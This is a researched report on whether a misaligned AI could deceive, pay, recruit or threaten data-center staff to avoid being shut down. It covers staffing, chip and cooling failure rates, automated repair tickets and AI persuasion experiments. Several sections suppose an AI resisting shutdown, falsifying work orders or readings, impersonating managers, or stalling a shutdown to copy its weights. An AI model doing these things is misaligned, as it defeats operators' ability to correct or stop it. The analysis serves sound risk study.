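# Data-center technicians, guards and contractors: could a misaligned AI use them, and could they stop it?

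## Who keeps an AI data center running, and why would a misaligned AI need them?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, that do the heavy computation of training and running AI models. The models are software, but they run only while people replace broken parts, maintain the pumps and generators, and control who enters.

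Some AI researchers worry that a model running in a data center could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI would usually have a reason to stay on, because it could do little to pursue its aims once switched off. It might try to deceive, pay, recruit or threaten the data center's workers into keeping it running, and they might notice, refuse or cut the power. Nobody has documented an AI trying this at a data center, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with AI models and from comparable human cases. Evidence about the workforce is more direct, though much of it comes from company announcements and surveys of managers.

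### What each group can touch and see

Operations teams work around the clock. Quartz, drawing on a staffing forecast by the Uptime Institute, an industry research and certification firm, lists critical facility engineers, heating and cooling technicians, mechanics, guards, and specialists in controls and monitoring. In Oracle's early job advertisements for its AI campus in Abilene, Texas, Data Center Dynamics counted at least 35 openings for data center technicians, several more for night technicians, three for site leads, and one each for a commissioning engineer and a physical security manager. Neither list includes cleaners, delivery drivers or equipment makers' engineers, probably because other companies employ them, but they also enter the buildings.

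Duties and access differ from site to site. The usual division is roughly this:

| Role | What they can touch | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Servers, accelerators, drives and network cabling | Fault lights, error logs and work orders (the tickets that tell them what to repair, where and by which procedure) |
| Electrical and cooling engineers | Switchgear, backup batteries, generators, pumps and chillers | The state of the power and cooling plant, at first hand |
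| Control-room staff | Alarms, equipment settings and, at some sites, remote switches | Telemetry (readings from sensors and equipment) for the whole building, mostly on screens |
| Guards | Doors, gates, badges and visitor lists | Camera feeds, and who comes and goes |
| Cleaners | Offices and corridors, sometimes the server halls | Rooms at quiet hours |
| Delivery drivers | Crates and pallets, normally no further than the loading dock | What arrives and leaves |
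| Equipment makers' engineers | The inside of the machines they service, including control software | Diagnostic data from their own company's equipment |

None of these people would normally see what an AI model is doing. An electrician can shut off power to a hall of accelerators but cannot tell from the switchgear whether they are serving customers or running something nobody requested. The staff who could tell work for the AI company, often in an office far away. Control-room staff have the widest view of the building, but they get most of it through software.

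Everyone in the table is an insider, which in security means anyone with authorized access to a site or system. This includes contractors, the outside workers or firms that a company hires, such as electricians or guard companies. An unwitting insider does harm without knowing it, for example by following a false instruction.

### The chain of employers

A data center's operator, the company that runs the building, may be neither the building's owner nor the AI company that uses it. For example, several companies are involved in Abilene, the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build data centers for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg News (2025), city agreements name Lancium, an energy startup, as the main developer. Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure were building the data centers with finance from JPMorgan Chase, and Oracle had leased them. When the first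 phase opened in September 2025, Crusoe (2025) described it as running on Oracle's cloud service. OpenAI's models run on that service. Data Center Dynamics found the management structure unclear even at the start, because OpenAI had operational responsibility for Stargate but Oracle appeared to run this site.

The workers on site are likewise split among several companies. Oracle advertised for server technicians. Crusoe told Bloomberg News that it expected jobs for technicians, turbine plant operators and maintenance workers. A guard there may work for a security firm, and the engineer who services a gas turbine may work for its manufacturer.

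Builders add to the number of people on site, because AI companies start using the first buildings while crews are still finishing the rest. An Oracle fact sheet (2025) reported more than 6,400 construction workers on the Abilene site every day, when one of the eight buildings was already running OpenAI's work. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (2026), Oracle executive Matt Souders later gave a figure of up to 9,000 workers on site and credited the work to "our partners' construction crews". The developers of the neighboring expansion first planned it for OpenAI and Oracle, but Microsoft ended up with it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026).

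Probably nobody at such a site knows everyone on it, though this is an inference from the structure that nobody has measured. Each company hires its own people, subcontractors send whoever is free, and the night shift may never meet the day shift. A badge system can hold a complete list of names, but a technician who meets a stranger in a corridor is more likely to rely on a uniform, a company name and a plausible work order. Sites that one company both owns and runs have a shorter chain of companies, although they use contractors too. Microsoft forecast that its Texas data centers would have 791 "full-time employees and contractors" by the end of 2026, Bloomberg News reported.

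### How many people there are

The best-known job figure for Abilene, 57, is the minimum number of full-time jobs the developer must create under its agreement with the city, at an average wage of $57,600. The Development Corporation of Abilene expected about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone, and Crusoe expected more than 100. Oracle's fact sheet listed nearly 1,700 permanent onsite jobs, but this covered both the campus and the nearby expansion that Microsoft has since taken over. The estimates differ by a factor of thirty, partly because they cover different areas and partly because a developer has reason to promise a city only what it is sure to deliver, while a company announcing a project has reason to quote a large number.

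For most other large sites, companies plan to employ hundreds of people. Quartz reports plans for about 500 permanent workers at Meta's data center in Louisiana and up to 600 at Microsoft's campus in La Porte, Indiana. The newer figures in Skinner (2026), *How many jobs do data centers create?*, include more than 300 employees expected at Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, and 750 full-time positions announced for Amazon's project in northwest Louisiana. These are forecasts, and few specify whether they include guards or visiting engineers.

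One source, JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), counts contractors separately. JLARC is the audit commission of the legislature in Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the United States. Several company representatives said that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contract workers. A George Mason University brief (2026) gives the same numbers, apparently from the same source, so it adds little independent support. JLARC's slides on the study list the jobs as facilities, engineers, IT, trades and security, but don't say which of these contractors fill. None of these counts gives a separate number for guards.

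Abilene is to have up to about 4 million square feet, the equivalent of 16 such buildings. At JLARC's ratio, it would have about 800 workers, 400 of them contractors. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio describes conventional data centers in Virginia, and AI data centers use far more power per square foot. The estimate falls between the city's minimum and Oracle's claim.

All of these staffs are small relative to the amount of computing equipment on site. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 509,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator) and 421 megawatts of power for the computers, with four of the eight buildings not yet confirmed as operating. With 57 workers, each would look after about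 8,900 H100-equivalents and more than 7 megawatts. With 1,700, each would look after about 300 H100-equivalents and a quarter of a megawatt, but this understates each worker's share because Oracle's number covers more buildings than Epoch AI had confirmed.

Shift work further reduces the number of people on site at once. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four people. With a staff of 100, all on rotating shifts, about two dozen would be on site at any time.

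### Shortage and turnover

Operators have trouble filling these jobs. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of 607 data center owners and operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% of 650 a year earlier. A third had trouble keeping staff, with 28% losing people to competitors and 10% to other industries (some reported both). On a separate question about skills, 38% of 572 respondents reported gaps in electrical roles, and 38% reported gaps in junior and mid-level operations.

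The staff who do the routine hands-on work also change most often. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), 64% of 418 owners and operators said employees had left in the past 12 months. Asked to name up to three roles with the highest turnover, 57% of 407 respondents chose junior and mid-level operations staff, 30% chose operations management and 29% chose electrical staff.

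Colocation companies, which rent out data center space to other firms, seem to lose people sooner. In Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), about half of 82 colocation respondents said that employees who left had typically stayed two years or less, compared with 29% of 120 respondents from companies that run data centers for their own use. The samples are small, and both surveys cover data centers of every kind around the world, including those of banks and telephone companies, so they do not measure turnover at AI campuses specifically. Donnellan and colleagues think that large AI facilities make the shortage worse because they need more staff and newer skills, and an AI company in a rented building is in much the same position as a colocation customer. If the pattern carries over, unfamiliar staff are normal at these sites, and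 many of the people doing repairs have not worked there long enough to know what is usual.

### Why a misaligned AI would need them

In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity through their numbers, without being much cleverer than people. He addressed only whether they could succeed, not why they would try.

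He supposes that training the first AI able to do a human remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operations used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. A company that had just trained such a system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and pay for more hardware.

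An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Under the same assumptions, Epoch AI's figure for Abilene would correspond to about five million of Karnofsky's AIs. Real workloads run well below the peak, and the computing power each AI would need is a guess, but even a tenth of that number would be a very large population for a few hundred people to keep running.

Karnofsky acknowledges that humans could unplug the servers, and that this would make things harder for the AIs, particularly if most of them ran in a few places that people could shut down or attack. He says they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate safely, and describes two main ways to get one. The AIs might recruit human allies, through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property. The authorities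 might find this hard to detect because a human would be the legal owner. Or the AIs might exploit security holes in a company's servers and use "fakery" to make the machines appear to be doing the company's work while they serve the AIs. He adds that AIs could spread across several such places or hide underground.

All this is speculative, as he acknowledges, and it deals much more with how AIs would acquire servers than with who would repair them.

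In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that an AI which wiped out humanity would still need people to keep its data centers running. Large staffs constantly fix online services that look automatic, and Lee expected the internet to fail quickly if the employees of a few big companies died. He also doubted that an AI could find helpers who would work for it for months or years and keep the secret from friends and family, since people trust those they know and meet in person. On this view, people could stop an AI that depends on their labor by refusing to work. Lee recommended keeping humans firmly in control of the physical world.

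AI Impacts, a research group, traced an AI's dependence on people back through the power grid and the makers of spare parts to chip manufacturing, where much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. It concluded that an AI that killed everyone without first testing its ability to replace them would be risking its own survival. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a policy research organization, gives his team's list of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. The list includes the ability to persuade humans to help it while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating afterwards without human support.

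The reply is convincing if the AI would kill its own maintenance staff, but weaker if it would keep them at work. AI Impacts argues that in the second case the AI would have to win over all the relevant people across a worldwide supply chain, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. But Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, finds it plausible that AIs could take and keep control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

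In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated how many people it takes to keep AI running. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She argued that the number matters for judging the danger, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough to keep an AI running. Lee thought that even a highly automated economy would need far more than thousands, since someone has to be at each mine and each telephone pole. He could imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces, but he hoped that people would not put up with it.

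Their number covers everything an AI population needs to last and grow, including chip factories and mines. Keeping one existing site running for a limited time takes much less. The headcounts above suggest it takes between dozens and perhaps two thousand people on site, plus a power supply and deliveries from outside. The dependence reply is therefore strongest over years and weakest over days or weeks. Those workers would not have to be loyal to the AI, or even know about it, because keeping the machines running is already their paid job. A misaligned AI would have to persuade them only if they were about to stop, or if it wanted a few of them to do something outside their normal work, such as ignoring an order to shut down.

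## How long would the machines run if these people stopped work?

If everyone who works at an AI data center stopped work but left the power on, most of its chips would probably still function a year later. The power and cooling equipment is a greater risk, because one failed pump, transfer switch or generator can shut down a whole hall until somebody fixes it. No published test seems to have left a large AI data center unattended, so estimates have to start from failure records at sites where people were constantly making repairs.

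### Slow decay

The classic record is from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on a family of language models, classifies every unexpected interruption during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. There were 419, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. (The counts do add up to 419, but the 30.1% printed beside the faulty GPUs should be 35.3%.) As a yearly rate, this gives:

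(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1%

If every fault permanently disabled a different accelerator chip, about 91% of the chips would still work after a year without replacements. But the chips work in groups, and a smaller share of groups would be fully intact. A common type of server holds eight chips, and the chance that all eight survive the year is 0.91⁸, or about 47%. Some newer racks link 72 chips closely enough to work as one large machine, and only about 0.1% of these (0.91⁷²) would be fully intact.

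These figures are pessimistic because many faults clear when software resets the chip or restarts the program. The calculation also assumes that faults strike at random, but a few bad machines cause many of them. In *From Detection to Recovery*, the infrastructure company Lablup Inc. (2026) found that three servers in a 63-server cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. When faults cluster like this, more of the other servers stay intact.

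### What newer failure rates change

Meta has since published data from a larger training job, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for this job, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 job. GPU computing faults and GPU memory together caused 30.3% of the interruptions in the newer job. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 3.2 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year.

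That large apparent improvement may not hold with 100,000 GPUs, for which the same paper reports one failure every 18 minutes, or about 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of those failures, their yearly failure rate would be back at almost 9%.

Lablup recorded ten GPU failures with error codes among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 55 days, a rate of about 13% a year. Ten is a small number to extrapolate from. Nvidia recommends a restart, a reset or a reboot for each of those error codes.

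The lowest rate comes from a cluster that serves models to users instead of training them. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, all at Nvidia, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts of model-serving programs on 918 GPUs over 18 weeks. The GPU appeared unharmed in 4,443 of these restarts, and the other 1,319 were ambiguous. The team logged only three GPU faults that required a reset, equivalent to about 0.9% of GPUs a year.

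The same calculation for each rate gives the following results after a year with no replacements:

| Source of the rate | GPU faults per year | Chips still working | Eight-chip servers intact | 72-chip racks intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 paper, 16,384 GPUs | 9.1% | 91% | 47% | 0.1% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 3.2% | 97% | 77% | 10% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 8.9% | 91% | 48% | 0.1% |
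| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 13.2% | 87% | 32% | Under 0.01% |
| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, 918 GPUs | 0.9% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

Since every row treats each fault as a dead chip, the true losses are probably smaller. How much smaller depends on how many faults need a person at the machine, and estimates of that vary widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which it resolved 73%. If those shares applied to the Llama 3 fault rate, between about 2.5% and 7% of chips a year would have a fault that a restart could not fix. This estimate is crude, because both studies include software failures and a remote reset would clear some of the remaining faults.

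Some faults need a specialist. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If that rate refers to servers, 54–78% of them would run for a year without a failure, which is close to the range from Meta's data.

Cables, switches and power supplies wear out too, though they stopped the Llama 3 job less often than GPUs did. Network switches and cables caused 35 interruptions in the 54 days, and power supplies caused three. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites monthly failure rates from Alibaba of 0.057% for the links between servers and their rack switches and 0.051% for the switches. Both come to less than 1% a year. But a broken rack switch can cut off every server connected to it unless the operator has installed a second one, as Alibaba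 has.

Even low failure rates create constant work for the staff of a large site. Meta's figures imply between 9 and 25 GPU faults a day at a site with 100,000 accelerators.

### Software that works around broken chips

A site with 91% of its chips working can have less than 91% of its computing power, depending largely on its software. Large models are usually trained with all the GPUs working in step, so one failure stops the whole job until it restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery took up to 10 minutes at around 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes of useful work in each 18, or 44%.

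Their solution divides the GPUs into groups of thousands, each of which holds its own copy of the model and trains on different data. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and it catches up with the others after restarting. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80%. The job can now continue while some chips are broken, though each group still needs working chips to run.

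Without these workers, an AI could keep itself running more easily than it could train a successor. Operators normally run many separate copies of a model. In Nvidia's cluster, each copy typically used eight GPUs or fewer, so a broken server reduced the number of copies but left the rest running. Software that can use partly broken machines would keep more chips in use. At the Llama 3 failure rate, about 84% of eight-chip servers would have at least seven working chips after a year, and about 80% of 72-chip racks would have at least 64.

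Operators also keep spares. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which draws on two and a half years of errors from a research supercomputer, projects that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. If each of its ten coded failures had permanently disabled a different server, the spares would have lasted two to three weeks. After that, the job would have had to run on fewer machines.

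Much of the remaining work is done on a computer. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times during 54 days of Llama 3 training, because automation handled the other interruptions. But that count covers the training job, not hardware repairs, and software that removes a faulty server from a job cannot replace the server's chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes some failures in serving a model that required someone to stop a program that kept crashing, or to mark a server as unhealthy when the automation was too slow. People can do this work remotely, and a capable AI with the right access could probably do it itself.

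Withholding repairs would therefore be a slow way to stop a misaligned AI. If nothing else went wrong, it might lose a tenth of its chips in a year.

### Sudden loss of power or cooling

Something else would probably go wrong. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey (Donnellan et al.), 47% of 715 owners and operators said they had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. Of the 85 who identified the main cause of their most recent outage, 56% named power, and no more than 13% named any other cause.

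In a separate Uptime survey, 129 respondents each named up to three of the most common causes of their power-related outages. Of these respondents, 39% named the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, whose batteries carry the load until generators start, 34% named transfer switches, which move the load from the grid to the generators, and 28% named the generators. All three protect the site when the grid fails, so a data center could run for months with a broken generator and then stop at the next power cut.

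Most operators install more of this equipment than they need. In the 2026 survey, 44% mostly used a complete duplicate set of power equipment and another 40% had one spare unit. A first failure therefore often causes no outage, and in a staffed building an engineer then repairs the broken unit. If nobody repairs it, the building keeps running with less protection, and a later failure can stop a hall. Uptime's outage figures come from sites where people were making these repairs, so an abandoned site would fail more often, although no source gives an estimate of how much more.

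A data hall can fail within hours when too few people are there, as happened at Microsoft's Sydney data center in 2023. On August 30, a thunderstorm caused a dip in the grid voltage that knocked out all five of the chillers then cooling a data hall. Only one of the two standby chillers started, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*. As few as three people were on site that night. They followed the emergency procedure and tried to restart the chillers by hand. Just under three hours after the voltage dip, Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in two halls, according to a timeline by database consultant Brent Ozar, *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). The outage lasted 46 hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*.

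After a storm stopped chillers at a Microsoft data-center campus in Australia, the company called its night staffing "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner" and raised the team from three to seven, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. Microsoft also said the restart procedure was slow for an event of that size and that it was looking at better automation. This is probably the closest real case to a walkout. Three people were too few to keep the halls running, and with nobody there the servers would presumably have overheated and shut themselves down. But these were conventional cloud halls, and the failure began with a storm rather than a lack of staff.

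AI halls can have much less time. Their chips produce so much heat in so little space that many sites cool them with liquid. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) notes that backup pumps take over in most failures, but that without them dense AI systems reach critical temperatures within seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit less than a second after the pumps lose power, and then shuts down to prevent damage. Both companies sell this kind of equipment, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Uptime Institute, which has less of an interest, also finds that liquid cooling can shorten the time a system keeps running during a power failure, and that one cooling fault may affect several servers.

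No technician could act within a second, so automatic backup has to keep a data hall running through the first moments of a failure. People are needed afterwards to repair a broken pump or stop a leak before the hall can restart.

AI sites may also have less backup than other data centers. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) note in *Annual outage analysis 2026* that companies built some large AI training sites quickly, with designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining and relatively little protection against failure, though newer sites seem better protected. They add that nobody yet understands how often these sites fail or why. Some also generate their own electricity around the clock, a practice too new to have much of a record. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, power faults caused most of one group of server failures, which the company providing the computers fixed promptly.

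A large campus would probably shut down in stages. A cooling failure in one hall might not affect the others, but a long grid failure could stop all of them. Backup generators might not start, and those that did would need fuel deliveries. A site with good equipment and a steady grid might run for months with nobody there, though an unlucky one might lose a hall on the first night. A misaligned AI that needed the site for years would therefore depend more on electricians and cooling engineers than on the technicians who replace its chips.

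### Would an empty building fail less often?

People cause outages as well as fixing them, so if they stopped work, they would make no more maintenance errors, but the equipment would also go without maintenance. Of 220 respondents to Uptime's 2026 resiliency survey, 92% thought human error had contributed to their significant outages, and 31% called it a major contributor. The most common problem was staff failing to follow procedures. Donnellan and colleagues give the example of an outage in late 2025 at a CyrusOne data center used by the exchange company CME. Someone made a procedural error while maintaining the cooling system, the chillers failed, and the resulting 11-hour outage disrupted trading around the world.

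In the best-known trial of running servers without people, Microsoft sealed 864 of them in a steel tank filled with nitrogen and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018. The company raised the tank two years later and reported that the servers had failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. It suspected that the dry nitrogen had helped, along with the absence of people to jostle parts.

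The trial is evidence that computers can run for years without repairs. It is much weaker evidence about an AI campus, because the tank held ordinary servers, the sea cooled them, and power came by cable from shore, where staff could look after the supply. An AI campus of several hundred megawatts has pumps, chillers, switchgear and sometimes its own power plant, and these are the parts most likely to need workers' attention.

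### What robots can do so far

Robots could eventually take over some of this work. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August that Meta is testing them on maintenance jobs ranging from swapping cables to restarting servers. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that several models are on trial at different campuses, and that one worker feared robots could replace 80% of the human workload. That figure is one person's guess.

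The robot tasks reported so far are at the server rack, where equipment is standardized and a robot can repeat the same movement thousands of times. Repairing a leaking pipe, replacing a transfer switch or rebuilding a generator is harder to automate because each job is different and often involves heavy parts or dangerous voltages. If robots spread in this order, they would first replace the people who slow the gradual loss of chips, but the site would still need people to recover from the failures most likely to stop a hall.

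Operators also remain wary of letting AI control the building's equipment. In the 2026 survey, 31% of 613 respondents said they would let a suitably trained AI adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

More automation would change the risk from a misaligned AI in two opposing ways. Each job that a robot takes over leaves one fewer person who could be bribed, threatened or deceived, but also one fewer who might notice an odd work order or refuse to carry it out. Robots get their instructions from software, so an AI that had gained control of that software could order a repair without having to persuade anyone.

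## Could an AI deceive staff into keeping it running?

Technicians already take many instructions from software. At some of the largest operators, programs detect the fault, choose the repair and write the work order, and a person carries it out. A misaligned AI would need to deceive technicians only if it wanted them to do something outside this routine. No published study seems to have tested such deception on data center staff, so the evidence on whether it could work comes from frauds against office workers and experiments on volunteers.

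### How a repair happens

Google has published a detailed recent account. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe a diagnostic model that the company had run for six months in more than 50 machine-learning clusters. When a server with eight H100s breaks down, the repair goes roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software reads telemetry and error data and takes the server offline | Software |
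| Testing | Stress tests run for many hours and return a verdict of healthy or unhealthy | Software |
| Diagnosis | The model estimates which of more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty | Software, except in the hardest cases |
| Work order | A set plan for each type of part gives the next action. For a processor, this is to reseat it (remove and reconnect it), then to replace it, then to replace the motherboard | Software |
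| Repair | A technician goes to the server and does the work | Technician |
| Confirmation | The tests run again, and the server either returns to service or gets another work order | Software |

If a server keeps failing, the case eventually goes to expert technicians, who diagnose it themselves.

Meta's process is similar. Facebook (2020), now Meta, described a program that checks each server for faults and others that try to fix them remotely, for example by reinstalling the server's software. The system writes a repair ticket only if those attempts fail. Meta (2021) described a newer version in which fixed rules or a machine-learning model chooses the action, and the system puts a ticket in a technician's queue if the repair needs physical work. In an older Facebook account of the same system, a technician who has replaced a bad drive marks the machine as repaired, and the software takes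 over again.

Automation has also removed some of the human checks between teams. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about a system for training AI on Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a repair process that used to take several days. One team found the failure and filed a ticket, and another verified it by hand before taking the machine out of use. Now the training system's software opens the ticket and attaches its diagnostic data. Azure's software accepts that data without human verification, withdraws the machine at once and starts a repair or a manual diagnosis.

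Operators have a commercial reason to automate more of the diagnosis. Google's model cut average repair time by 18.3% on H100 servers and 16.1% on servers with TPUs, Google's own accelerators, compared with an older system of hand-written rules. The H100 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 225 repairs and has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. Automated diagnosis now covers 93.9% of H100 cases, up from 83.1%, which presumably leaves experts to diagnose about 6% of cases instead of 17%.

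Google's model labels parts as faulty or sound. It cannot hold a conversation or make plans, so it could not scheme against its operator. To misuse the work orders, a misaligned AI would first have to take control of software like this or feed it false readings.

Technicians still judge what the software tells them to do. Wen and colleagues worried that a model that ordered unprecedented repairs might damage hardware or lose the technicians' trust. One of their two methods for choosing a repair therefore rules out actions that technicians have rarely or never taken in similar cases. They designed this filter to catch the model's own mistakes, but it might also stop some strange orders that an attacker tried to pass through the model. It would not stop a strange order that entered the ticket system by another route.

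It is uncertain how much judgment technicians will keep. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED, says one Meta data center worker complained that the company now wanted "smart hands", people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions". This is one unhappy employee's view, and a Meta spokesperson said the company was training and hiring more workers. But the complaint fits the published accounts, in which software takes over more of the diagnosis and people keep the physical work.

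### What operators would let AI decide

Operators in general are more willing to let AI advise staff than to let it control equipment. Donnellan and colleagues asked data center owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow an AI to make, assuming that it had adequate training on historical data:

| Decision | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
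| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment settings | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shift arrangements | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configuration | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Respondents said what they would allow AI to do, and their sites may use it for more or less than that. The survey didn't specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of a simple forecasting program and others of a chatbot.

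The uses that most respondents would accept shape what staff believe. If a site allowed only the top three, its AI could not operate a pump or a switch, but it would rank the alarms that control-room staff see, identify equipment that needs attention before it fails, and draft the procedures that technicians follow. A misaligned AI there would have to work through people, and it would write much of what they read.

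Staff might not doubt what they read, either. On average, more than 90% of 610 respondents in the same survey were very or mostly confident in their operational data, including its accuracy and completeness. They are probably right in normal conditions, because most errors in telemetry are accidental and someone eventually finds them. The survey doesn't show how they would react to falsified readings.

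### Ordinary maintenance needs no lie

A technician who replaces a failed accelerator does the same work whether the server runs a customer's chatbot or copies of a model that nobody authorized. The work order lists a machine and a part, and the fault is real. An AI trying to get the server back in service would benefit from reporting the fault accurately. An electrician who services a generator, or a driver who delivers fuel for it, also does the same work in either case.

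This evidence is close to the question because large operators already work this way every day. Most of the work that keeps a site running is ordinary. Asking a colleague would not protect the technician from being deceived, because the colleague would see the same real fault and give the same advice.

Deceiving staff into keeping an AI running has two limits. First, staff maintain machines that the company believes it is using, so a misaligned AI would have to hide among legitimate work, as in Karnofsky's scenario of servers that only appear to be doing the company's jobs. Second, staff ordinarily maintain the machines only while the people in charge want them on. Once those people order a shutdown, the AI would have to get somebody to disobey, delay or misunderstand the order.

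### A false reason for unusual work

An AI in that position might give staff a false reason to keep the power on. It might call the stop order a drill or a mistake, or warn that a sudden shutdown would damage equipment. It might also invent a reason for work that the repair system would never have ordered.

Whether staff would believe an AI depends partly on how persuasive AI is, which researchers have measured in other settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

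Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The debaters, who included four world champions, did worse than the AI systems even though they had helped to choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. An earlier paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), also reported that AI was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive.

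The AI was also more persuasive when people made a small real decision. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. A data-center technician is more likely to get a short message, a work order or a phone call than 15 minutes of dense argument, so a misaligned AI might be only as persuasive there as a very good human debater, though that could still be enough to deceive the technician.

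Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

But technicians have two advantages over those volunteers. They know their equipment, so they may recognize a false claim about a chiller where a layperson would miss one about government policy. The experiments offer weak evidence for this, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Technicians can also check the claim by inspecting the chiller themselves.

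The larger difference is in what people are asked to do. The volunteers were changing an opinion or giving away pennies, and nobody had told them not to. A control-room engineer who ignored the company's shutdown order would be risking their job, so we can't use a 13-point shift on an opinion scale to estimate how likely the engineer would be to disobey. The experiments also measured only how well the AI could persuade people when researchers told it to, not whether it would try on its own.

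The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the team contacted again after 5 to 10 months. This would be a problem for an AI that had to keep someone deceived for a year, but it would matter much less if the AI only needed to delay a shutdown by a few hours, perhaps to copy its model weights elsewhere.

### Impersonating a manager or client

An AI could impersonate someone whose instructions staff normally follow, rather than argue with staff. Criminals already impersonate people in this way, sometimes with the help of AI.

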